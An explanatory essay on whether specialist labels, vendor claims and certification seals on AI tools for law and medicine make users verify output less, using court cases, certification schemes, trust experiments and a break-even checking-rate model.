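# Do specialized or certified AI tools make users check less?

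## What "specialized", "certified" and "checking" mean

Specialized AI tools are products that a company builds or sells for one profession or task, such as legal research or diagnosis. They compete with general-purpose models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which companies sell for all kinds of use. Sellers of specialized tools usually present them as safer for professional work because they are more accurate, better sourced and sometimes certified. Even if that is true, users may miss a larger share of a tool's errors if they check less when they expect it to be right. The number of errors in a finished brief or prescription depends on how many the tool makes and how many its user catches.

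Suppose a lawyer uses a general chatbot to find precedents. She has read about judges punishing lawyers for citing invented cases, so she looks up every citation. A month later, her firm buys a research assistant from the publisher whose law reports she has used since law school. She asks it the same sort of question, gets an answer with linked citations, and files the brief without opening the links. Her briefs may still contain fewer false statements than before if the new tool errs far less often than the chatbot, but they may contain more if it errs only somewhat less often.

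In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), Steven Howe, a lawyer with a 40-year career, drafted two appeal briefs with CoCounsel, the AI product of the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, and filed them without properly verifying the authorities. The briefs cited real sources but attributed to them three quotations that appear in none of them. The opinion does not cover how Howe treated general chatbots, so it cannot show that the publisher's name made him less careful.

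### What goes into a specialized tool

A seller can make a tool "specialized" by restricting its database, having it retrieve documents from that database, training the model further, designing an interface for the profession, or adding a brand. CoCounsel Legal combines all of these. As Thomson Reuters (2026) described it at its August launch, the product runs on a software kit from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and draws on the company's Westlaw and Practical Law collections. One feature, a table for reviewing up to 10,000 documents, uses Thomson Reuters' own language model. Lawyers can draft with the product inside Microsoft Word, and the company also cites its 175 years of knowledge. A specialized tool and a general chatbot can therefore share much of their technology, so it matters whether each added element changes the answers, the user's trust in them, or both.

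The database and the retrieval system work together in a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When a user types a question, the system first searches a collection for documents that seem relevant. It then gives their text to the language model along with the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam. If a user asks for the year of an obscure court decision, a model without documents has to rely on its training, and it can give a plausible wrong year as fluently as the right one. A model that has been given the case record can copy the year from it.

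Either step can go wrong. The search may return a case from the wrong jurisdiction, or one that a higher court has since overruled, and the model may misread a suitable document. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's legal assistant for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. It returned an opinion from a real case, with a real citation, but another judge had written it.

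Whether the Wilgarten answer counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Magesh and colleagues apply the word to any response that contains false information or wrongly asserts that a source supports a statement. They class a correct answer with no citation as incomplete. Some sellers have used the word only for citations to documents that do not exist, and under that definition the Wilgarten answer is not a hallucination. The wider definition is more useful for studying checking, because a misused real case is harder to spot than an invented one. To catch the misuse, a lawyer has to read the case, judge its authority and compare it with the claim.

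Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, found that supplying source documents improved models' answers more than medical training did. They had models write the conclusions of 81 published medical meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier studies), and a panel of AI judges scored the results from 0 to 5. Without documents, the general model Gemma 27B scored 1.77 and its medically trained counterpart MedGemma scored 2.17. When the researchers supplied the abstracts of the underlying studies, the scores rose to 2.58 and 2.72, so the training then made little difference. When the researchers reversed the factual claims in the abstracts, both models fell to about 1 because they included the false claims in their conclusions. Stronger models in the same test, Gemini Flash 2.5 and O4 Mini, did no better than about 1.2. A restricted database therefore protects users only to the extent that its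 contents and the search that selects from them are sound.

Extra training can even make a model worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a small general model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a medically trained version of it on two tests of medical vocabulary. The medical version did worse on both and was more overconfident about medical terms, which could mislead a user who takes confidence as a sign of expertise. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over, but the pattern fits what sellers themselves report. The legal AI company Harvey (2025) found that seven newer models, run inside its system, beat the version of the system it had tested less than a year before. Thomson Reuters (2026) describes its own legal model as on par with leading general ones in early evaluations.

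An interface mostly changes how much effort checking takes. A link that opens the cited paragraph makes a check quick, while a polished draft in the firm's own template may look finished before anyone has read the sources. A brand can change what people expect of an answer without making the answer more accurate. In the *Cassata* litigation over an alleged house collapse, a junior attorney used AI to generate an argument and did not confirm its validity. *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York State Bar Association article, reports that her supervisor believed the firm had recently obtained an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw. It is unknown whether he would have checked a brief from ChatGPT more closely.

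### Who vouches for the tool, and for what

A vendor claim is a seller's statement about accuracy or safety that no outside body vouches for. The seller chooses the test, if there is one, and decides what to publish. For example, Ramanathan (2026), who heads Thomson Reuters' legal business, writes in *CoCounsel Legal* that licensed attorneys define the correct output for each type of task, and that a new capability must measurably improve against that benchmark before release. He says the testers examine the reasoning as well as the final answer. He describes no test of whether the lawyers who buy the product check its output.

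Vendor claims also vary in strength. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which is defensible if it means only that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would meet that standard if it answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

A third-party seal is a mark from an outside body indicating that a product met stated criteria. The criteria often concern the company rather than the product. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks, and how they monitor systems after release. According to the certification body DQS, an accredited auditor examines the organization in two stages and returns periodically. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for a product's answers,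 and the auditor does not measure what customers do with them.

The certificate that the auditing firm MSECB (2025) issued to Thomson Reuters covers the company's "management system" for providing AI in two Westlaw products and CoCounsel. The headline of Thomson Reuters' announcement, *CoCounsel Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2025), presents the product itself as certified, although the text underneath explains that CoCounsel now falls within the certified management system. A busy lawyer could easily conclude that an independent party had tested CoCounsel's answers.

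Hospitals have a similar option. In 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that it covers how an organization handles governance, data management, bias and monitoring, and does not validate individual products. An outside body could design a seal that tests answers, or even users, but neither of these two does.

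Regulatory clearance is a public authority's permission to market or use a product for a stated purpose. American lawyers' research software doesn't need it, but much medical software does. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants clearance for medical software. The manufacturer tests the product and the agency reviews the evidence. On the most common route, the manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent, in safety and effectiveness, to one already legally on the market.

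Whether the evidence covers the user's behavior depends on the product. For software that sorts scans by urgency, manufacturers typically compare its output with expert diagnoses, and no doctor makes decisions with the software. For software that marks suspicious spots for a radiologist, they often run a reader study, in which radiologists interpret the same images with and without the marks. Over-reliance can show up in such a study as lower accuracy, but the readers know they are in a trial, and the study may not record how often they look beyond the marks.

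Some software is exempt from clearance on the presumption that doctors will check its output. The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US statute, excludes certain decision-support programs from the FDA's device rules if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Nobody has to show that clinicians actually do this. The EU AI Act puts more weight on the person. It classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and makes ongoing human oversight a condition of deployment, as *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes, but this duty doesn't measure how well people oversee the AI.

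Cockpit certification goes further in this respect. For large airliners, US rules require the manufacturer to show that any failure with catastrophic results is extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. A separate rule requires the manufacturer to show that qualified pilots, trained on the equipment, can safely perform all the tasks it serves. The design must also help pilots manage their own foreseeable mistakes, as far as practicable. Manufacturers therefore put pilots in simulators and test aircraft as part of the case for approval. The pilots who later fly the airliner need a qualification for that type and return regularly for simulator sessions, where instructors simulate equipment failures.

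Medical clearance comes with no equivalent license for the doctor. A radiologist may start using a newly cleared program after a short introduction and never again see an error deliberately planted in its output. However, a cockpit trial lasts only days or weeks, so it cannot show how a pilot watches an instrument that has been right for ten years. That gradual change in attention matters most to whether users check less. "Certified" therefore means quite different things in an airliner, where a regulator has judged the equipment with its crew, and on a legal publisher's website, where an auditor has judged the company's procedures.

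### Doubting, checking and relying

None of these assurances describes what users do next, and "trust" is too vague a word for it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three things that researchers often treat as one. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need a check. Verification is comparing the answer with an independent source before acting on it. Reliance is letting the answer influence the decision, whether or not the user has checked it.

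Skepticism, verification and reliance can each occur alone. A doctor finds a chatbot's suggested dose oddly high, has no time to look it up, and prescribes what she had already decided on. She was skeptical, but neither verified the dose nor relied on it. A junior lawyer looks up every citation because the firm requires it, expecting no errors and finding none, then drops the cases because the partner has abandoned the argument. He verified the citations without doubting or relying on them. An accountant who copies a filing deadline from a tax tool into the calendar without a second thought relies on the tool without doubting or verifying it.

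The junior lawyer may be less unusual than he sounds. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students and frequent chatbot users. About 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, while 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. People who trusted chatbots more did not detectably report checking them less. Each rating came from a single self-report question, so the survey could have missed a weak link, and people may overstate how often they check. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a label reduces checking just because an experiment shows that it raises trust.

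Verification can also be more or less thorough. A lawyer who had confirmed only that Howe's cases existed would have accepted them all. The checking rate is the share of outputs that a user verifies, and the detection rate is the share of errors that the user finds among the faulty outputs he or she checks. Verification also requires an independent source. CoCounsel Legal includes a feature that assesses whether a cited authority supports a given assertion. A lawyer who then reads the authority has verified the claim, but one who reads only the feature's assessment has compared two automated outputs from the same company.

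### The names for checking too little

Psychologists named these failures well before chatbots, largely from experiments with pilots. Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts how Kathleen Mosier and colleagues divided it into two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a lawyer cites an overruled case because no warning appeared beside it. A commission error is following a tool's wrong advice despite available evidence against it. Howe's invented quotations fit that description, since the real opinions were available to read.

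One answer from an AI legal assistant can lead a user into both errors if it misstates one case and leaves out another that goes against the client. The user can catch the misstatement by opening the cited sources, but has to run a new search to find the missing case.

Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), traced both complacency and automation bias to how people divide limited attention. This is why people skip checks most often under a heavy workload. The opposite failure is disuse, which means neglecting a helpful aid, often after too many false alarms.

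Whether a user is complacent depends on how often the tool is wrong as well as how much the user checks. A lawyer who opens one citation in ten is probably complacent if the tool gets one in five wrong, but she may be spending her time sensibly if it gets one in ten thousand wrong.

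## When less checking outweighs fewer errors

The argument that a specialized tool can err less than a chatbot and still leave more errors in the finished work has four premises:

1. Calling a tool specialized or certified raises users' trust in it.
2. Users who trust a tool more check its output less.
3. When users check less, more of the tool's errors reach the final work.
4. The tool's gain in accuracy is too small to make up for those extra errors.

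All four conditions have to hold for the same users and the same product. To show that a label raises trust, researchers have to give people the same answers with and without it, because better answers would raise trust on their own. The label must also make those people trust the tool more than they trust a chatbot, which they may already trust a lot.

Greater trust reduces checking only if behavior follows attitude, and Pyae's survey found almost no correlation between the two. According to Williams (2026) in *From Process to Evidence*, they can diverge because trust leads to reliance only in combination with other factors, such as perceived risk and self-confidence.

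Skipping a check lets an error through only if the check would have caught it. Rereading an AI-drafted brief doesn't reveal that a controlling case is missing, so a lawyer who stops rereading loses no protection against that kind of error.

Whether the gain in accuracy is too small to make up for less checking depends on the product. Vals AI (2025) scored several legal products and a general one within four points of each other. Williams cites error rates of 17–33% for legal research tools and 58–82% for general models, but these come from separate studies with different methods.

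### The break-even checking rate

Let e be the tool's error rate, v the checking rate and d the detection rate. A share e of the outputs is wrong, and users catch a share v × d of those, so:

net error rate = e(1 − vd)

A specialized tool (s) and a general one (g) leave equally many errors when e_s(1 − v_s d_s) = e_g(1 − v_g d_g). Dividing by e_s and solving for the specialized tool's checking rate gives the break-even point:

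v_s = [1 − (e_g/e_s)(1 − v_g d_g)] / d_s

The specialized tool leaves fewer errors as long as its users check more than this share of its outputs.

In an example with invented numbers, a general tool gets 40% of its answers wrong. Its users check 80% of the answers and find 90% of the errors in the ones they check, so they catch 72% of all errors and 11.2% of the answers stay wrong. A specialized tool gets only 20% wrong, so its users can miss twice as large a share of the errors, 56% instead of 28%, before more answers stay wrong than with the general tool. They need to catch only 44% of the errors, which they can do by checking about 49% of the answers.

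| Tool (invented figures) | Answers wrong | Answers checked | Errors found when checked | Answers still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 40% | 80% | 90% | 11.2% |
| Specialized, checked as often | 20% | 80% | 90% | 5.6% |
| Specialized, checked half as often | 20% | 40% | 90% | 12.8% |
| Specialized, errors harder to spot | 20% | 70% | 60% | 11.6% |
| More accurate specialized tool, unchecked | 10% | 0% | – | 10.0% |

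The share of errors users find when they check matters as much as how often they check. A specialized tool's errors may be harder to spot, because a misused real case looks sounder than an invented one and because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If users find 60% of the errors in the answers they check, they have to check about 73% of the answers to break even. If they find fewer than 44%, checking every answer isn't enough.

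A specialized tool that errs less than 11.2% of the time is better than the general one even if nobody checks its output. But if a specialized tool is no more accurate than the general one and its errors are just as easy to spot, it is worse as soon as its users check less.

The break-even rate also depends on how often people checked the chatbot's answers. If they checked every one, only 4% stayed wrong, and they would have to check 89% of the specialized tool's answers to do as well. If they checked only a fifth, 32.8% stayed wrong, and the specialized tool would leave fewer errors even if they checked nothing. The argument that less checking outweighs fewer errors is therefore strongest for careful professionals, because their checking can fall the most.

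Two experiments tested whether real gains in accuracy make up for lost effort, and their results were opposite. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to pick job applicants for their mathematical ability. Some had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, others had one that was right about 75% of the time, and all of them knew their AI's accuracy. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and made less accurate decisions. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters. Neither AI was labeled as specialized or certified, so the experiment shows only that real accuracy can reduce effort enough to cancel its benefit.

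Dell'Acqua also proves that this can happen with perfectly rational users, assuming that effort always leads to the right decision. Users get everything right with a useless AI, because they do all the work themselves, and with a perfect AI, even though they do none. With an AI anywhere in between, they sometimes accept a wrong recommendation because it looks safe enough. Athey, Bryan and Gans similarly conclude in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that an employer who needs staff to put in effort has a reason to invest less in the AI's reliability.

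In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people online to judge whether statements were true and showed them an AI's probability estimate for each one. Confident estimates also reduced effort in this study, but not enough to cancel the benefit of the better information. The participants were untrained, whereas Dell'Acqua's recruiters had expertise they could stop using. Lawyers and doctors are more like the recruiters in that respect.

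### When skipping a check makes sense

The main objection to the argument is that people should check a better tool less. The American Bar Association accepts this in Formal Opinion 512, which, as Williams recounts, lets lawyers verify less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the tool.

A check prevents a loss only if the answer is wrong and the user finds the error. It therefore pays when

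e × d × (cost of a missed error) > cost of the check

leaving aside the time it takes to fix what the check finds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a check takes ten minutes and that a missed error costs the lawyer 40 minutes for an apology and a corrected filing. Checking a chatbot answer saves her 0.4 × 0.9 × 40 = 14.4 minutes on average, so she checks them all. Checking the specialized tool saves her 7.2 minutes, so she checks none. She has misjudged nothing, and yet the share of wrong answers in her finished work has risen from 4% to 20%.

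If an error takes up those 40 minutes and does no other harm, the switch was still a good one. She saves ten minutes per answer and lets through 16 more errors per hundred answers, so the switch is worthwhile as long as each error does less harm than losing 62.5 minutes would. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this figure the break-even defect cost and proposes that studies of AI and productivity report it. A tool with a higher net error rate can therefore still be worth using if each error does little harm.

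The answer changes when missed errors also harm someone other than the person checking. Suppose each one also takes up 20 hours of the client's time. A ten-minute check of the specialized tool now saves an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 1,240 minutes, or almost four hours, but only 7.2 minutes of that is the lawyer's own time. If she counts only her own time, she will stop checking any tool with an error rate below about 28%, though she should keep checking until the rate falls below about 0.9% if she counts the client's time too. Between those rates, she has a reason to skip the check even though the client has a reason to want it. A doctor has the same conflict with a patient when not looking up a dose would save a minute.

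*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a general model of this conflict. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or accept the AI's result unchecked. She picks the option that best suits her own costs and rewards, but her employer has more at stake in the result than she does. In the model, a more capable AI can lead workers who are poor at checking to stop doing the task themselves and accept its output unchecked, which leaves the employer worse off than before. The shift can be abrupt, because a small change in the AI or the worker can change which option is best for her. The loss is larger when workers overrate the AI, but it can occur even when they don't.

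People do seem to make roughly this trade-off. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), 731 participants across five studies looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for accuracy or made the AI's explanations easier to check. Court sanctions work similarly, by making the lawyer bear part of the client's loss. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-drafted briefs for this reason, though some don't, as Howe's briefs show.

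A user can also shorten a check instead of skipping it. Lijo models a worker who looks for a hidden error and, if there is one, needs five minutes on average to find it. The longer she looks without finding one, the less likely it is that the draft contains an error, and she stops when another minute is no longer worth it. If repairing an error takes ten minutes and missing one loses ten hours, she stops when the chance of a remaining error is about 0.85%, whether the tool's error rate is 40% or 20%. A better tool therefore saves her time but leaves the same risk of error in her work, unless its error rate is below 0.85%, in which case she doesn't check at all.

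If a label persuades her that the tool is ten times more accurate than it is, she stops checking when she believes the risk is 0.85%, but it is really 8.5%. In this model, overrating a tool that still needs checking, by any amount, leaves more errors than correctly judging a worse tool. The constant 0.85% depends on Lijo's assumption about how people find errors. It varied when he tried other assumptions, but overrating never reduced the number of errors under any of them.

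Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewers checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told them the true rate, they caught every wrong figure. When he told them the rate was 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it, so the extra errors came entirely from checking less.

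A more reliable tool doesn't always justify less attention. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and finds that it doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is.

### Complications

The net error formula assumes that users choose which answers to check at random. In practice they check the ones that look doubtful, so checking half the answers may catch most of the errors, or hardly any if the wrong answers look sound. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a user who accepts an AI's confident recommendations and redoes the doubtful ones. Making the AI more accurate on the doubtful cases then does not help, because the user ignores its answers there. A less accurate AI can be the better partner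 if its confident answers are more often right. They trained models with a higher expected payoff on this basis, but the realized payoff fell in most of their tests on real data.

A single error rate can also hide large differences between tasks. In *The Checking Problem* (2026), one model was right 93% of the time across a set of tasks for regulated firms but only 32% of the time when reconciling accounts. Someone who used the overall figure to decide how much to check would check the reconciliations far too little.

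Errors also differ in severity, but the formula counts a misspelled judge's name and a missed drug allergy equally. Suppose one tool leaves 11.2% of answers wrong and one in 50 of those errors is grave, while another leaves 10% wrong and one in ten is grave. The second tool looks better by the formula but leaves more than four times as many grave errors.

Checking can also introduce errors, since users sometimes "correct" answers that were right. If f is the share of right answers that a user spoils when checking them, the net error rate becomes e(1 − vd) + (1 − e)vf. Take a tool that errs 10% of the time, with v at 0.8 and d at 0.9 as before. If the user spoils one in ten of the right answers she checks, 10% of the answers end up wrong, the same as if she had checked nothing. Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of harm when the AI was confident. Participants were less accurate than if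 they had simply followed it, mostly because they overrated their own information. This is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends testing whether AI users leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors.

Finally, a check may rely on the same source as the tool. If the assistant uses a database that lists an overruled case as good law, a lawyer who checks its answer there will confirm the mistake. Her check raises v, but its detection rate for that error is zero, and it can make her more confident in the wrong answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help. Wrong AI advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first, but this rose above 10% when AIs agreed on the same wrong answer.

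### Compared with no tool

A firm choosing between two products can compare a specialized tool with a chatbot, but a lawyer who has never used AI needs to compare it with her own work. If h is the share of answers she gets wrong unaided, the tool reduces her errors only when e_s(1 − v_s d_s) is less than h. Suppose h is 8% in the invented example. She then has to check 67% of the specialized tool's answers, not the 49% needed to match the chatbot. If she checks a share between those rates, the tool leaves fewer errors than the chatbot but more than she would make unaided. If the tool's errors are the harder kind to spot, even checking every answer only matches her unaided error rate.

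Unaided work can contain serious errors, though. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled against people who never responded to the lawsuit. In 4% of the cases, defects should have prevented the judgment entirely. The researchers then built an assistant solely for this task, which cites the passages in the case file behind each recommendation, and tested it with 66 law students. Students who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who worked alone, so its benefits outweighed any harm from its wrong advice.

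*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which law students did six legal tasks with Vincent AI, a specialized legal tool, with OpenAI's general model o1-preview, or with no AI. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while work done with o1-preview contained more. This result may not hold for practicing lawyers with a deadline, who may check less than students in a trial.

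People can also do worse with an AI than without one. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays both with and without an AI. Alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases, and the AI alone did so in 36.8%. With the AI's help, the clinician took about a third less time and matched the experts in 39.5%. The drop from the clinician's unaided result was two cases, too few to prove anything about the tool, but comparing the aided result with the AI's alone would have shown an improvement.

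## Do specialist labels and certification seals lower users' guard?

*Certified But Imperfect*, by Wischnewski, Scharmann and colleagues (2026), reports the experiment that comes closest to answering this question. According to a machine-written summary of the paper, 644 people worked online with an AI that identifies bacterial infestations. The system had a certificate for some participants and was unreliable for some. Participants rated their trust and vigilance before and after using it.

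Average trust was higher for the certified system than for the uncertified one (3.53 vs. 3.19), and average vigilance was lower (3.67 vs. 3.87). Both differences are consistent with certification lowering users' guard. But because participants gave these ratings before using the system, the vigilance scores can only show how watchful they felt or meant to be, not how much they checked.

The drop in vigilance is also small. If checking fell in the same proportion, by about 5%, users who checked 80% of a chatbot's answers would check 76% of a certified tool's. In the earlier hypothetical example, they needed to check only 49% to be better off with the certified tool. A rating scale doesn't convert directly into a checking rate, but a small change in attitude would have to produce a much larger change in behavior before the label did net harm.

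Once people had used the system, its reliability influenced both ratings most, and the certificate no longer directly affected either. A certified system that performed badly fell further short of expectations than an uncertified one, which indirectly lowered trust. Experience can therefore correct a first impression, but only if users find out about the errors. A lawyer who files answers without opening the links may not hear of a mistake for months, and her first impression may last until then.

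The summary also links certification to more appropriate reliance, especially on the unreliable system. The measure behind this finding, relative AI reliance, is how often users switch to the AI's answer when they are wrong at first and the AI is right. Someone who accepts everything the AI suggests therefore gets a perfect score. Because a higher score can reflect either good judgment or a lowered guard, the finding is not clear evidence against the argument. To tell which it reflects, researchers also have to count how often users who are right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

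### Seals and stated trust

Most other experiments on seals ask people to imagine an AI system instead of using one. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 Swiss adults who matched the census by age and sex. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated how much they would trust the AI in each. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation developed and companies can earn by passing an outside audit. Participants rated the same systems again as if each had the label.

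After all participants saw the label, their average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 out of 100 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. About 71% said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had a label. However, no comparison group rated their trust twice without seeing the label, and participants could easily guess which answer the researchers expected the second time.

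The audit behind the label covers 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Under reliability, for example, a company must do what it can to keep the service running. Several interviewees noticed that the label gave no information on accuracy. The label still raised trust in AI diagnosis, where accuracy matters most to the patient.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design that randomly assigned who saw a label. In the first study, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that screens applicants with a fictional AI called MyJob. Some also saw a badge for trustworthy AI, with a text explaining what it meant. All participants then rated their trust in the system's ability by scoring statements such as "MyJob is competent" from 1 to 7. The second study added a more detailed badge listing seven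 requirements from a European Commission expert group. The third used only the detailed badge and included low-stakes systems that recommend music and television series.

The rating scales differ, so the last column of the table gives each rise as a share of its scale's full range.

| Study | Participants | Label | Rise in rated trust | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | 302 | Digital Trust Label | 9.1 | 9% |
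| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | 302 | Digital Trust Label | 6.6 | 7% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, study 1 | 128 | Simple badge | 0.95 | 16% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, study 2 | 232 in three groups | Simple badge | 2.06 | 34% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, study 2 | 232 in three groups | Detailed badge | 2.63 | 44% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, study 3 | 846 | Detailed badge | 0.79 | 13% |

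The detailed badge's effect was more than three times as large in the second study as in the third. The researchers recruited participants for the first two studies through social media and direct messages, and nearly half were students. For the third, they used a panel chosen to resemble the British population. They also told the third study's comparison group that the system had not received a label, which, if it had any effect, should have widened the gap. The 13% from the third study is therefore probably the best guide to how the public would react.

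High stakes did not reduce the label's influence. Scharowski and colleagues found a larger effect for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and de Almeida and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two. Participants may have assumed that the certifier had already taken the higher risk into account.

The third study also tested how a label on one system affects ratings of an unlabeled one. Each participant rated two systems. People who saw one labeled and one unlabeled system rated the unlabeled one's ability at 3.92, while people who saw no labels rated the same system at 4.21. A seal on a specialized tool might therefore make users more wary of a general chatbot. They would then check the chatbot more, which would widen the difference in checking between the two tools and raise the break-even rate.

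This might not happen outside an experiment, because the researchers said the unlabeled systems had not received a certificate, and a chatbot's home page displays no such notice.

Some seals do not affect users' trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system. Trust rose only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. A machine-written summary of another experiment, *Explained or Certified?*, reports that a seal had no effect on trust among 436 people who used an AI to choose a breakfast. Trust averaged 3.86 with the seal and 3.89 without it. The seal was new to all participants, and the choice had low stakes.

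In two conjoint experiments with 203 German participants, the choice of certifying organization also had the largest influence on how trustworthy an AI seemed. Conjoint experiments vary the features of something and measure how much each feature affects people's judgments of it. The criteria and frequency of certification had a moderate influence, and self-certification by a company had almost none. A vendor's own accuracy claim may therefore do little to lower users' guard, while a seal from a respected body may lower it a lot, even if the seal's criteria have little to do with accuracy.

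For high-risk uses, the German participants trusted certificates for the application itself more than certificates for the company's management system, which is the kind that covers CoCounsel. Many people probably wouldn't notice the difference. In the study by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants wanted verification of the AI system more than any other kind of assurance, but they understood verification seals the least.

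### Why higher trust need not mean less checking

The participants in these surveys had no answers to check against a source. Someone who imagines applying for a job through MyJob, for example, is the person being judged, and if she trusts the system, she is willing to submit her CV. A lawyer using a research assistant has to decide whether to open a link to check its answer, which is a different decision.

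Even among people who use an AI's answers, stated trust is a poor guide to behavior. Pyae's survey found almost no correlation between trusting a chatbot and double-checking it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI. The paper proposes that trust at a given moment matters more, so that someone who has just reported high trust in an assistant is more likely to accept its next piece of wrong advice. A label seen on a sales page would then matter only if it still affected the user's trust when the answer appeared, perhaps weeks later.

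Trust and reliance can also change separately. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) suggests that taking part in a debugging exercise can change how much people rely on a system without directly changing how much they say they trust it. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general, but particular false statements from an AI still influenced them as much as before.

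*Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of research on AI advice, finds that people who report less trust in the advice do not consistently rely on it less. Several of these results concern falling trust. A rise in trust caused by a seal could affect reliance differently, though nobody has shown that it does.

Some users also check any AI tool's output so little that a specialist label or certification seal can hardly make them check less. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a specialized tool for systematic literature reviews, which requires users to stop and review its work at set points. After a short session, 63 participants rated how far they trusted its summaries without further checking. The average was a neutral 3.02, but 22 participants (35%) gave a 4 or 5. Those who expected the tool to save them more time also tended to trust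 its unchecked summaries more. The study did not test the same summaries under a general chatbot's name, so it is unknown how much of this trust came from the tool's specialization.

Professional duties can keep people checking even if a label makes them trust the tool more. If a firm requires its junior lawyers to look up every citation, they will check nearly all of them whatever they think of the tool. A label could still make those checks more superficial, but a survey about trust wouldn't show that either.

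The experiments provide better evidence that labels lead people to use a tool in the first place. In Scharowski and colleagues' survey, average willingness to use an AI for hiring rose from 36 to 64 out of 100 when it had the label. In de Almeida and colleagues' third study, intention to use a system rose from 3.40 to 4.04 out of 7. More use can put more of a tool's errors into finished work even if each user checks as carefully as before. If 5% of a tool's answers stay wrong after checking and a firm goes from 100 questions a week to 200, the tool adds ten errors a week instead of five. Whether the firm is worse off depends on how many mistakes its lawyers would have made on those questions without the tool.

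### Specialist labels and product names

A specialist label states what a product is for but, unlike a seal, doesn't mention an inspection. Such a label can change people's opinion of identical content. In *Technology and Roles* (1996), Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and Glenn Leshner showed people the same news and entertainment programs on television sets with different labels. Some watched the news on a set labeled for news and the entertainment on a set labeled for entertainment, while others watched everything on a set labeled for both. The people with the specialist sets rated the programs more highly.

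Koh and Sundar (2010) reported a similar effect in online shopping, where people trusted recommendation agents more if the agents appeared to specialize in one kind of product. These experiments support the idea that specialist labels increase trust, but they provide little evidence about whether people check less, because viewers and shoppers have little reason to verify what they see.

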